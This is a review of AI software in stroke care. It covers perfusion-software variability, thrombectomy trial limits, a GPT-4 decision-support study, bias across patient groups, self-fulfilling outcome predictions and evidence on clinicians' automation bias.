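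The software's settings matter even when the scan is good. Thormann, Faltass and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of CT-perfusion software packages and validation with true infarct core*, processed scans from 65 patients in two products, one of them with three settings. Thrombectomy had restored blood flow almost completely in every patient, so the infarct on a later CT was a reasonable check on the software's estimate. The median infarct was 7.3 mL.

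| Software and setting | Median core | Patients with core overestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Cercare | 6.5 mL | 50% |
| syngo.via, default | 40.7 mL | 81% |
| syngo.via, default with smoothing | 18.1 mL | 69% |
| syngo.via, blood flow below 30% | 24.3 mL | 73% |

The last column counts any excess, however small. Cercare looks best in the table, but it could badly underestimate large infarcts. The largest infarct in the study was 273 mL, and the largest core Cercare reported for any patient was 94 mL.

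Researchers do not agree on whether the usual 30% threshold is too high or too low. *Comparison of two automated CT perfusion software packages*, a study of 327 patients, found that the threshold tended to overestimate the core compared with an early MRI. Zedde and colleagues cite work in which it did not overestimate the final infarct after thrombectomy and may have underestimated it. The studies differ in when they measured the infarct and how soon blood flow returned, so a single correction factor would not fix the problem.

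### The same patient, a different product

Suomalainen and colleagues ran the Helsinki scans through RAPID and up to three other products. The average differences in core volume were small, but the products could give very different volumes for the same patient. For 95% of patients, the difference between MIStar and RAPID fell between −26 and +22 mL, and the difference between syngo.via and RAPID fell between −116 and +92 mL.

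These differences change who appears treatable. Among patients whose scans went through both Olea and RAPID, 23% had a target mismatch according to Olea but not RAPID. In the comparison of syngo.via with RAPID, the figure was 17%. Of Olea's extra cases, 22% were plainly wrong because the patients had not had a stroke. RAPID was the standard for comparison only because the major trials had used it. It made similar errors, showing an underperfused area in 61 of the 257 people in the study who had not had a stroke.

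Buoso and colleagues report that core volumes measured by different software products can differ by up to 15 to 20 mL, enough to move a patient across a 70 mL limit. One hospital might measure a core of 62 mL and treat the patient, while another measures 78 mL on the same scan and refuses treatment.

Switching to a different program can also exclude patients who had little chance of benefiting. *Does variability in automated perfusion software outputs for acute ischemic stroke matter?* reanalysed scans from EXTEND, a trial of late thrombolysis that had used RAPID to select patients. With MIStar, 29 patients no longer met the criteria, and nine of those had a core above 70 mL. None of the nine recovered well, and two died of brain bleeds after receiving the drug. Without the 29, the benefit of treatment rose from 5 to 8 percentage points. The analysis was done after the trial and the numbers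 are small, but it suggests that the choice of software can affect patients as well as measurements.

### When new trials move the limits

The 70 mL limit comes from trial design. DAWN and DEFUSE 3, the trials that established thrombectomy as a treatment up to 24 hours after a stroke, selected patients who had a small core and much more tissue at risk. Treatment worked for those patients, but the trials could not show that it failed in patients with larger cores because they had not enrolled them. Even so, many doctors came to regard a large core as a reason not to treat.

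Later trials tested that assumption. SELECT2, published in 2023, enrolled 352 patients who had either a low ASPECTS, meaning widespread early damage on plain CT, or a core of at least 50 mL. At three months, 20% of those who had thrombectomy were independent, compared with 7% of those given medical treatment alone. TENSION, published the same year, enrolled 253 patients with a low ASPECTS and found that thrombectomy reduced disability and lowered the risk of death by about a third.

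The benefit in SELECT2 was large for such severe strokes, but four in five treated patients still did not regain independence. If a team refused all of these patients because of core size, about 13 fewer in every 100 would regain independence. The 2026 American guideline now supports thrombectomy for some of them.

One of Buoso and colleagues' patients, a 94-year-old man, had a core of 88 mL and an underperfused area of 136 mL. He fails two of the older criteria because his core is above 70 mL and the ratio of underperfused area to core is only 1.5. These measurements may be accurate and still not justify refusing him treatment. Buoso and colleagues note that scans like his usually go with a poorer prognosis and a higher risk of bleeding, so his doctors would have good reason to hesitate. They should base their decision on those risks, his age and his wishes rather than on the 70 mL limit.

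An outdated limit can persist in a hospital's protocol, in a doctor's memory, or in software that sorts patients into suitable and unsuitable, and updating the software fixes only the last of these. The limit does most harm when the measurement is also wrong. If a patient scanned in the first hours has a true core of 50 mL and the software adds a ghost core of 26 mL, the total of 76 mL puts her over the limit. Buoso and colleagues caution that relying only on perfusion scans in straightforward early cases may delay treatment or exclude people who qualify for it.

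Trusting the scan can also lead to treatment that a patient should not have. Arun Talkad directs stroke care at a hospital group that is extending RAPID to its rural hospitals. In NPR Illinois' *OSF expands AI use to assess strokes*, he says doctors can now treat patients at six, eight or 12 hours if "the AI technology is saying that this is still an early stroke". Trials support selecting late patients this way, and Talkad says neurologists combine the scan with their examination of the patient. But the 82-year-old man's second scan also looked like an early stroke, when his plain CT indicated that it wasn't.

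### Asking a chatbot whether to give thrombolysis

General-purpose language models have no validated scope in stroke. The most detailed early test of one is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the version it used. In *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management* (2025), Shmilovitch, Katson and colleagues gave GPT-4 the written notes and scan reports, but not the scans, of 100 consecutive stroke patients from a hospital in Haifa. The model scored each patient from 1 to 7 on whether to treat at all, whether to give thrombolysis and whether to perform thrombectomy. The researchers ran every case five times, averaged the scores, and compared them with the treatment each patient had received and with the opinion of a stroke specialist who did not know the patients' outcomes.

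GPT-4's recommendations matched actual treatment well for thrombectomy (AUROC 0.94) but less well for thrombolysis (0.77). It recommended thrombectomy for all 42 patients who had undergone it, but thrombolysis for only 38 of the 48 who had received it. It also recommended thrombolysis in 11 cases where the specialist did not, which is more worrying than the reverse because the drug can cause a fatal bleed.

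Only 82 of the specialist's 100 decisions on whether to treat matched what the hospital had done, so the specialist was an imperfect standard too. GPT-4 disagreed with the specialist on 20 of these decisions. After reading GPT-4's explanations, the specialist preferred its answer in three cases and found it acceptable in two more.

Some other explanations contained basic mistakes. GPT-4 linked one patient's right-sided weakness to a narrowed artery on the right side of the brain, although that side controls the left side of the body. In another case, it followed the guideline and recommended treatment for a man with active throat cancer and cognitive decline. The specialist would not have treated him, because he was receiving palliative care and had little time to live.

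The test was also easier than real use because Shmilovitch and colleagues excluded patients whose final diagnosis was not stroke and patients with incomplete records. Doctors in an emergency department have to decide before the final diagnosis is known, and Buoso and colleagues write that nearly half of suspected stroke admissions turn out to be something else. Because the test left out these patients, it did not measure how often GPT-4 would have recommended thrombolysis for someone having a seizure or a migraine.

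Averaging five answers also helped. Agreement between runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and every single run did worse than the averaged answer. A doctor on a night shift is likely to ask only once. The model also did worse without the doctors' notes on how the patient presented. Its AUROC, measured against the treatment patients actually received, fell from 0.80 to 0.70. Some of its skill may have come from clues in what the doctors chose to write down. The researchers think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the notes did not state a treatment preference and the model often disagreed with the doctors.

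A model can rank patients well by risk and still overestimate that risk, as GPT-4 did when predicting death within 90 days. Its AUROC was 0.89, better than that of two models built for the purpose. But its average estimate of the risk of death was 55% for patients who died and 32% for those who survived, or about 35% across the group, while only 13% died. Families given these estimates would, on average, have been told a risk nearly three times the actual rate.

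Beyond the GPT-4o experiment in the first section, which relied on a tightly structured prompt, there is little evidence on later models. Urfy and Mir also cite a study that found factual errors in about 22% of the reports generated by models that interpret medical images. That study was not about stroke, so the rate is only a rough indication of the risk in stroke care. Another study they cite counted 1,055 publicly available chatbots customised for health, none with approval from American, European or Australian regulators. A doctor can open one of these as easily as a search engine, and may assume from its medical name that it has been tested when it has not.

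### Patients and hospitals missing from the data

A tool can perform well on average and still work poorly for particular groups of patients. The clearest stroke example comes from stroke-prediction models. In research by Hong and colleagues, which Urfy and Mir review, the C-index was 0.76 for white people and between 0.64 and 0.69 for Black people. The C-index is read much like the AUROC, so the models were clearly worse at ranking Black people by risk. Newer machine-learning methods did not close the gap.

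These models guide prevention, so the figures do not show that LVO or perfusion software has a gap of the same size. But the causes Urfy and Mir describe could affect acute care too. Patients may differ from those in the training data, for example because a different type of stroke is more common among them or their hospital scans differently. Most training data come from academic centres in high-income countries, largely from East Asian and European populations.

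The records may also be wrong in a consistent way. If doctors have often missed strokes in Black patients, a model trained on their diagnoses will learn to miss them too, and more data of the same kind will not help. Urfy and Mir think this may explain why the newer methods failed to improve the predictions.

A model trained where thrombectomy is available around the clock may also give misleading predictions in a rural hospital where patients wait hours for a transfer, even if the patients are similar.

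Developers can force a model to perform more equally across groups. Engelhard and colleagues, also reviewed by Urfy and Mir, narrowed the gap in stroke prediction this way, but the predicted probabilities within each group became less accurate. A hospital that serves mostly white patients may not notice either problem in its overall results, so any local check of a tool should report accuracy separately for each group.

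## Why can an accurate outcome prediction lead to a wrong treatment decision?

An outcome-prediction tool estimates how well a patient will recover, but a team deciding on thrombectomy needs to know how much the procedure would improve that recovery. Even if every prediction is accurate, relying on them can therefore lead the team to treat the wrong patients. Acting on a prediction also changes the patient's outcome, so a harmful decision can make the model appear accurate.

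### A poor outlook and a large benefit

Suppose a hospital can transfer only one of two patients for thrombectomy. Patient A has a 10% chance of independence without thrombectomy and 20% with it. Patient B has a 70% chance without it and 75% with it. A model that predicts outcome would rank B higher, because his outlook is far better with or without treatment. But thrombectomy would make ten more people independent out of every 100 like A, and only five more out of every 100 like B. A team that withheld thrombectomy from patients with poor predicted outcomes would therefore withhold it from A, who stood to gain more.

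Statisticians write Y₁ for the outcome a patient would have with treatment and Y₀ for the outcome she would have without it. These are her two potential outcomes, and the treatment effect is the difference between them. If Y = 1 means independence, the effect for patients with characteristics x is:

benefit(x) = P(Y₁ = 1 | x) − P(Y₀ = 1 | x)

Luijten, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) note in *A CT imaging-based prediction model of functional outcome* that nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without thrombectomy. A model trained only on people who had thrombectomy estimates the outcome with it. A model trained on both treated and untreated patients that does not account for who was treated estimates a blend of the two outcomes.

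A patient's prognosis still has some bearing on how much they benefit from treatment. Many models assume that treatment multiplies everyone's odds of a good outcome by the same factor, which was about 1.9 for thrombectomy in the seven randomised trials that Luijten and colleagues pooled. With that factor, a patient with a 2% chance of independence would gain about 2 percentage points, one with a 40% chance would gain 16, and one with a 95% chance would gain about 2. Patient A would gain 7 points and patient B 12, the reverse of the example. So a poor predicted outcome does not prove a large benefit either, and *Beyond Recanalization*, a September 2026 review, warns against assuming that high risk means greater benefit. Which patient gains more depends on how the treatment works in each of them, and an outcome prediction alone does not show that.

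Trials show that patients with a poor outlook can still gain a lot from treatment. In the pooled thrombectomy trials, 46% of patients became independent with the procedure and 28% with standard care, a gain of 18 percentage points. In SELECT2, the trial of patients with large cores, 20% became independent with thrombectomy and 7% with standard care, a gain of 13 points. A doctor who saw only the 20% figure might well have judged the procedure futile.

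Luijten and colleagues also looked at signs of an ageing brain on the first CT, such as shrinkage, damaged white matter and calcified arteries. Patients with these signs recovered less well, but the researchers found no evidence that thrombectomy worked less well for them, though their test could have missed a modest difference. A doctor who decides against thrombectomy because a patient's brain has shrunk is assuming that a patient likely to recover poorly will also benefit less from treatment.

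Counting only independence hides some of the benefit too. If a patient who would have been bedridden (mRS 5) instead walks unaided but needs help at home (mRS 3), both outcomes count as failures. *Do scoring systems help us to estimate prognosis after mechanical thrombectomy?*, a German registry study, suggests that outcome scores may matter less for choosing whom to treat as doctors offer thrombectomy to more people likely to keep severe deficits. It suggests the scores are more useful after the procedure, when doctors and families discuss what to expect.

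### Why records of past patients can mislead

Training a model on thousands of old cases and comparing treated with untreated patients is not enough to show whether treatment helps. Doctors chose whom to treat, and their reasons also affect how patients do. Researchers call this confounding by indication.

In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, 100 have mild strokes and 100 have severe ones. A drug raises the chance of independence by 10 percentage points in both groups, from 60% to 70% for mild strokes and from 20% to 30% for severe ones. Doctors give it to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. Of the 100 treated patients, 38 become independent, compared with 52 of the 100 untreated patients. The raw records therefore make a helpful drug look 14 points worse than no treatment.

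*A machine learning study of the effect of thrombolysis on outcome* (Pearn, Allen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 168,347 ischaemic strokes from the stroke registry for England and Wales between 2016 and 2021. Of the patients who received thrombolysis, 35% left hospital with an mRS score of 0 or 1, compared with 33% of those who did not receive it, and 14% died, compared with 12%. Taken at face value, these differences would mean that thrombolysis barely improves recovery and slightly raises the risk of death.

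But the treated patients had worse strokes, with a median NIHSS score across the registry of 9, against 4 for the rest. They were also slightly younger and less disabled beforehand, which biases the comparison the other way. Pearn and colleagues built a model that accounted for stroke severity, age, earlier disability, atrial fibrillation, the hospital, and whether the exact time of onset was known. They then used it to estimate what would have happened to each treated patient without the drug. The model estimated that thrombolysis given at the very start of a stroke would multiply the odds of an mRS of 0 or 1 by about 2.5, and that the effect would fade to nothing after about five and a half hours. Pooled trials had estimated 2.0 and 6.3 hours.

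The close match is encouraging, but researchers could check it only because the trials existed. Pearn and colleagues acknowledge that factors missing from the registry may have skewed their results. For instance, a doctor may notice that a patient looks too frail for the drug, but the registry may not record this. For a treatment without trials, a model with the same flaw would give estimates that look just as certain. The same caution applies to VALIDATE, a stroke decision-support tool that displays predicted outcomes under four treatment strategies side by side, because those predictions are only as reliable as the comparison behind them.

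### What MR PREDICTS adds, and how well it works

Randomised trials avoid the problem because they assign treatment at random. MR PREDICTS is a free online tool based on MR CLEAN, a Dutch trial of thrombectomy. A doctor enters eleven items, including the patient's age, NIHSS score, ASPECTS, blood glucose and the expected time to the procedure. The tool estimates the patient's chance of independence with and without thrombectomy, and the difference is the predicted benefit.

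*Outcome Prediction Models for Endovascular Treatment of Ischemic Stroke*, a systematic review that also tested the models on new patients, rated MR PREDICTS and the THRIVE-c score the best published models. Only MR PREDICTS predicts both the outcome and the benefit of treatment.

Predicting the benefit was much harder. Venema, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Outcome and Endovascular Treatment Benefit*, tested the original version on 1,242 patients from six other trials. Its C-statistic for independence, which is read like an AUROC, was 0.74. To test the predicted benefit, they matched each treated patient with an untreated one who had a similar prediction, and noted which of the two did better. They then compared two such pairs at a time. The pair with the larger observed benefit also had the larger predicted benefit in 53% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.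 Venema and colleagues caution that this measure is new and needs its own benchmarks.

The model also underestimated the benefit, predicting an average gain of 14 points when patients gained 19. The gap was especially large in the fifth of patients with the lowest predicted benefit. A hospital that had used the tool to turn these patients away would have denied treatment to people who benefited more than predicted.

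Venema and colleagues then updated the model. In a later analysis by Luijten and colleagues, the share of correct comparisons rose to 69%. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Luijten and colleagues refitted the model to the trials, leaving one out at a time for testing, and matched patients on their characteristics instead of their predicted benefit.

It is still hard to identify patients who should not have thrombectomy. Among 3,156 patients in a Dutch registry, the updated tool predicted a benefit below one point for 135. Four of the 72 whose arteries reopened became independent, as did two of the 63 whose arteries stayed blocked. This hints that thrombectomy does little for such patients, but the numbers are very small. The registry also has no untreated patients, so the researchers had to use patients whose procedures failed as a substitute. They concluded that most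 people who reach a thrombectomy centre within six hours should have the procedure whatever their characteristics. They think the tool could help in doubtful cases, such as a clot in an M2 branch or a patient who would need a transfer.

The benefit of randomisation also extends only to the kinds of patient who entered the trials. The trials behind MR PREDICTS enrolled few patients who were already disabled or whose first scan showed widespread damage, and Luijten and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to them. Doctors are probably most tempted to consult a model about these patients.

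Most stroke models don't attempt the comparison. According to *Beyond Recanalization*, AI studies in the field mainly produce probabilities of bad events such as bleeding or swelling. For some tools, predicting the outcome is enough. Li, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested one of these, MR PREDICTS @24H, on recent patients in *Validation and simplification of the MR PREDICTS @24H model for outcome prediction*. The model predicts recovery to help plan rehabilitation, and it makes its predictions a day after thrombectomy, when the decision about the procedure has already been made.

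### Predictions that make themselves come true

Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die in hospital, but only 70 of them would die with full care. The doctors trust the model and withdraw life-sustaining treatment from 90 of the patients, who all die. The other ten receive full care, and seven of them die. The hospital counts 97 deaths among the 100 predicted and concludes that the model is accurate. If the 90 were typical of the group, 27 of them died because their doctors believed the prediction. A new model trained on these records would predict that such patients almost always die.

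This is a self-fulfilling prediction, and the usual checks on accuracy can miss it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved when this happens in a simplified setting. Patients have one yes-or-no characteristic x. Before the model arrives, the hospital treats either everyone or no one. Afterwards it treats a patient only if the model's prediction f(x) exceeds a threshold λ:

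treat if f(x) > λ, otherwise do not treat

They call the model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once the hospital follows this rule, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old policy.

Suppose a model predicts each patient's chance of a good outcome, and a hospital starts treating only patients with good predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if the treatment helps everyone, the model's AUROC can't fall after this change, however good or bad the model was to begin with. The AUROC goes up whether the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, but the effect on patients differs. A hospital that used to treat everyone now withholds a useful treatment from patients with poor predictions, while one that used to treat no one now treats patients with good predictions and harms nobody.

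Suppose a group has equal numbers of patients like A and patients like B, and a model ranks every patient like B above every patient like A.

| Policy | A independent | B independent | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: treat everyone | 20% | 75% | 0.78 |
| After: treat only those with good predictions | 10% | 75% | 0.83 |
| Before: treat no one | 10% | 70% | 0.81 |
| After: treat only those with poor predictions | 20% | 70% | 0.75 |

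In the first pair of rows, the hospital stops treating the A patients, and half as many of them become independent. The gap between the groups widens, so the model separates them better and its AUROC rises. In the second pair, the hospital uses the model to find the patients with the worst outlook and treats them. Twice as many of them become independent, the gap narrows, and the AUROC falls. A quality manager who looked only at the AUROC would therefore choose the harmful policy over the useful one.

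Calibration gives a better warning, though an incomplete one. In the first pair of rows, the model predicted that 20% of A patients would be independent and only 10% were, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated on the old data and stays well calibrated after the hospital starts following it, then for every kind of patient either the treatment did not change or the treatment makes no difference. Such a model has therefore not improved anybody's treatment.

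Calibration would not reveal this problem if doctors in the training hospitals were already withdrawing care from such patients. The model would predict 97 deaths from the start and remain perfectly calibrated while doctors continued to withdraw care.

The proofs cover only one characteristic, a single threshold and a uniform earlier policy, and real hospitals are more complicated. In simulations of the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models at ordinary treatment effect sizes, and AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They argue that hospitals should judge a model by patients' outcomes, ideally in a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to it.

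### The ICH score and early limits on treatment

Stroke teams still rarely use AI outcome predictions on wards, so the evidence that predictions affect whether patients die comes from the ICH score, which doctors add up by hand. The score grades intracerebral haemorrhage, a bleed into the brain tissue, from 0 to 6. Patients get points for reduced consciousness, a large bleed, blood in the brain's fluid-filled chambers, a bleed in the lower back part of the brain, and old age. The score's developers wanted doctors to describe severity in the same terms, and urged caution about using it to predict outcome.

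In *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, Massad, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 12,426 patients with a recorded ICH score in Florida hospitals between 2013 and 2022.

| ICH score | Treatment withdrawn | Withdrawn within 48 hours | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 13% | 2% | 6% |
| 3–4 | 58% | 24% | 39% |
| 5–6 | 73% | 51% | 66% |

Of the patients who died in hospital, 73% had a recorded decision to withdraw treatment. Checking the ICH score against deaths therefore partly means checking it against doctors' decisions to withdraw treatment. The 2016 review *The critical care management of spontaneous intracranial hemorrhage* makes the same point about such scales in general.

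The score was the strongest predictor of withdrawal in the Florida data, ahead of age, but that doesn't prove that it drove the decisions. An 85-year-old in a deep coma, with a large bleed that has spread into the brain's fluid-filled chambers, is just as ill whether or not anyone calculates her score of 5, and her family may choose comfort care for good reasons. Four in five patients in the registry had no recorded score, and doctors withdrew treatment from at least 25% of them, compared with 27% of those with a score. If recording the score were the main cause of withdrawal, the gap would probably be wider. Region, insurance and race also predicted withdrawal, which suggests that the decisions did not depend on medical severity alone.

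There is better evidence that early limits on care cause deaths. Brizzi, Abul-Kasim and colleagues (2012), in *Early do-not-resuscitate orders in intracerebral haemorrhage*, cite North American studies that linked such orders to higher mortality, though sicker patients would be more likely to have an order. Stronger evidence comes from an English hospital where survival improved markedly after it introduced a bundle of urgent treatments for brain haemorrhage. Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose*, report that a fall in do-not-resuscitate orders during the first 24 hours accounted for the improvement. Such an order should rule out only an attempt to restart the heart, so if fewer orders meant many more survivors, staff had probably been withholding other care too. The study covered one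 centre and had no randomised comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

Guidelines from American and German medical societies tell doctors not to rely on the score alone. The American Heart Association's 2015 guideline recommended recording a severity score but discouraged basing a prognosis on any single one, according to the review *Prognostication after intracerebral hemorrhage*. In 2023 the American-based Neurocritical Care Society and its German counterpart published a joint guideline, *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues). The panel found no single factor or score reliable enough to base a decision to limit life support on. It advised doctors to wait until a patient has had at least 48 to 72 hours of intensive care before giving a prognosis, except for patients with the most devastating brain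 injuries. The panel deliberately set a strict standard for reliability because a mistaken decision to stop treatment is so hard to reverse.

The panel also rejected the max-ICH score as a sole guide. Researchers developed it from patients who received maximal treatment, so that withdrawal of care would not distort it. This removes one bias but may introduce another, because doctors probably gave maximal treatment to the patients they expected to do better.

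The exception for devastated patients is hard to apply because doctors have to decide what counts as a clearly poor prognosis. According to the 2026 study *The ICH score combined with the CRP/albumin ratio*, current guidelines advise against limiting treatment in the first 48 hours unless the prognosis is clearly poor from the start or the patient has a living will. In Florida, half of the patients with a score of 5 or 6 had treatment withdrawn within those 48 hours.

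### Are doctors' own predictions any better?

A fair defence of prediction models is that doctors make prognoses anyway, and theirs are also unreliable. Hwang and colleagues note that clinicians often disagree widely about the prognosis of the same patient with a brain haemorrhage. If models were banned, families would have to rely on the prognosis of whichever doctor was on duty.

Research that Nicholson reports from the 2026 neurology congress supports this. On CT data from the MR CLEAN trial, AI models again predicted three-month outcomes better than neurologists. The neurologists were too optimistic overall and overestimated the benefit of reopening the artery, but they gave too much weight to old age and male sex as bad signs. Predictions from the AI models and MR PREDICTS were not too optimistic overall. Less experienced neurologists became more accurate with MR PREDICTS, while the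 most experienced gained little. Some of this work is unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet check it.

These results are good evidence for using models to predict recovery. They don't show whether seeing a prediction helps doctors make better treatment decisions, because the studies measured only how accurate the predictions were. Correcting a doctor's optimism could even harm patients. A neurologist who put her patient's chance of independence at 30% may be less inclined to offer thrombectomy after learning that it is 15%, even though the treatment could help the patient just as much.

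It also matters why clinicians consult a model. Hu, van Hoorn and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers of the Use of Prognostic Models*, reviewed 15 studies of clinicians' views in acute neurology, including head injury as well as stroke. In nine, clinicians valued the models for helping them talk to patients and families, though three studies reported concern that people would misinterpret the risks. In six, clinicians valued being reassured about their own judgement. In brain haemorrhage, that reassurance may be worth little. A doctor who expects a patient to die may treat a matching score as a second opinion, even though the score and the doctor's judgement are based on the same age, the same scan and the same history of patients whose treatment was stopped early.

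## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice, and why?

How often clinicians follow wrong advice from an AI tool depends on their experience, the kind of mistake, and how researchers measure it. In the most detailed stroke study, false marks on MRI scans led readers to report a nonexistent stroke 10% to 26% of the time. In a mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong. A tool that misleads clinicians this often can still improve their average accuracy if it is right often enough.

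### What stroke studies have measured

To measure overreliance, researchers need to know what a clinician decides alone and what she decides after seeing a wrong output. Few stroke studies report these separately. Many report one average instead. *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, for example, reports that radiologists' accuracy rose by about six points, to about 94%, with software. *Development and evaluation of a deep learning-assisted diagnostic support system* tested five radiologic technologists on 100 head CTs and found a clear gain in five of 30 comparisons. Averages like these combine scans the software read correctly with scans it misread.

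No study seems to have tested how readers respond to wrong LVO alerts or ASPECTS scores. *Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow* counted 11 treatable blockages that LVO software would have missed if it had worked alone, but this does not show what a doctor would have done when no alert came. The 2020 analysis plan for *Real-world Independent Testing of e-ASPECTS Software (RITeS)*, a study of ASPECTS software, included among its third-tier outcomes whether seeing the software's overlay changes treatment decisions.

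*Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (Jeong, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a proper test. Five doctors in South Korea, four trainees and a neuroradiologist with four years' experience, read 250 MRI scans twice, four weeks apart, once with software that outlines suspected strokes and once without it. More than half of the scans showed small or very early strokes that are easy to overlook, and 80 showed no stroke. With the software, the doctors found 91% of the strokes, compared with 75% without it. They also reported a stroke on 16% of the scans that showed none, compared with 11% without the software.

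The software put false marks on 42 scans, each read by five readers. The marks led to false reports in 31 of the 210 readings (about 15%). Individual readers ranged from four false reports (9.5%), for two of them, to 11 (26.2%).

The errors that misled clinicians were mostly plausible ones. Distortions at boundaries, such as where the brain meets the skull, caused about 40% of the software's false marks across the hospital's records but rarely misled anyone. Of the 19 marks that did mislead a reader, 11 were in the internal capsule or the pons, deep parts of the brain where small strokes are common. A doctor who quickly checks whether a mark looks reasonable will therefore catch only the implausible errors.

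The 15% is a rough figure. People sometimes change their minds between two readings of the same scan without any help, and some of the 31 false reports may have arisen that way. The readers also knew nothing about the patients' symptoms, which in practice would have exposed some of the false marks. JLK, which makes the software, took part in the research.

Errors of omission may be rarer, at least among radiologists looking for brain haemorrhage. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective multicentre study, reports that the software missed 45 bleeds, all of which the radiologists found. The radiologists missed 12 bleeds that the software had detected. If they saw those results and dismissed them, underreliance did more harm in this study than overreliance. The study recorded no bleeds missed by both, but it could easily have failed to count bleeds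 that nobody noticed. Its results also may not apply to stroke doctors who are waiting for a phone alert.

### What experiments in other fields have measured

The other measurements come from outside acute stroke. The most closely related study is on brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without software. On ten of the scans, the software marked a false finding, such as a harmless loop in a vessel. Without the software, the three least experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the marked spot was normal. With it, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of nine. The three most experienced readers were certain 19 times either way.

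In a 2012 systematic review, Goddard and colleagues proposed a strict measure of automation bias, based on how often someone who was right without advice switches to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that rates in the reviewed studies ran from 6% to 11%. Most of those studies involved choices between fixed options, such as whether to prescribe a drug, and few involved images. Citing a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, *Stuck on Suggestions* also reports that faulty decision support makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. At that rate, a doctor who is wrong in 20% of cases unaided would be wrong in about 25%.

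Rosbach and colleagues applied the strict measure to pathology. They asked 28 specialists, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a specialist who had been right when working alone moved to the wrong side of 25% after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

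That 7% can't be compared directly with Jeong and colleagues' 15%, which counts only scans with a false mark. The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the software was right and could not have misled anyone. If the software had been on the wrong side of the cutoff in 140 of the estimates, a quarter of the total, the specialists would have given up a correct answer in at least 27% of the cases where they could have done so.

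The pathology experiment also measured anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on a person's own estimate. A standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and one means she adopted it completely. Suppose a pathologist's own estimate is 20% and the software wrongly gives 40%. If she settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. She has moved only halfway towards the software's estimate, but she has crossed the 25% threshold and turned a correct decision into a wrong one. The specialists averaged 0.51 on a version of this scale that always lies between zero and one. Giving half the weight to an independent adviser can be sensible, but the specialists also moved towards the software's estimates when those were poor, although not as far.

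Stroke tools produce many numbers, such as core volumes and predicted chances of recovery, that feed into yes-or-no decisions. Anchoring could therefore matter in stroke care too, but the experiment did not test this.

The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

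| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The size of these drops is partly due to the study design. Ten correct answers in a row are likely to make people less careful, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time might soon lose its users' trust. The table also compares results after right and wrong suggestions, without showing how the radiologists did with no suggestion. If some of the 12 mammograms were hard, the radiologists would have made mistakes on them anyway.

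Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment of this kind with written records instead of images. In their preprint, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, 21 clinicians and trainees each read four real case histories and were asked whether the child should be referred for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, a tool underlined the relevant sentences and suggested an answer. Participants were right in 62.5% of the 32 decisions where the tool was right and in 40.0% of the ten where it was wrong. Without the tool, they were right 66.7% of the time.

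In one case, the researchers had mistakenly left a sentence in a child's notes stating that the child had autism. The tool suggested that the child did not. Only two of the six people who saw that suggestion got the case right, compared with three of the six who read the notes without the suggestion. These numbers are far too small to prove anything, but it is striking that four people agreed with the tool when the answer was in the notes.

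### Time pressure and workload

Doctors treating an acute stroke have very little time, so it matters whether time pressure makes people follow wrong advice. The evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues ran a ten-second on-screen countdown during half of the pathology estimates. The specialists gave up a correct answer 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown. When they did, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Across all the estimates, the average weight they gave the software rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

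So time pressure seems to make people rely more heavily on the advice, even if it does not make them reverse their decisions more often. With only 19 cases in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in frequency. Studies outside medicine have found both more and less reliance on automation when people were short of time. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a stroke call, where a doctor has to examine the patient, phone a relative and read a scan before the window for thrombolysis closes.

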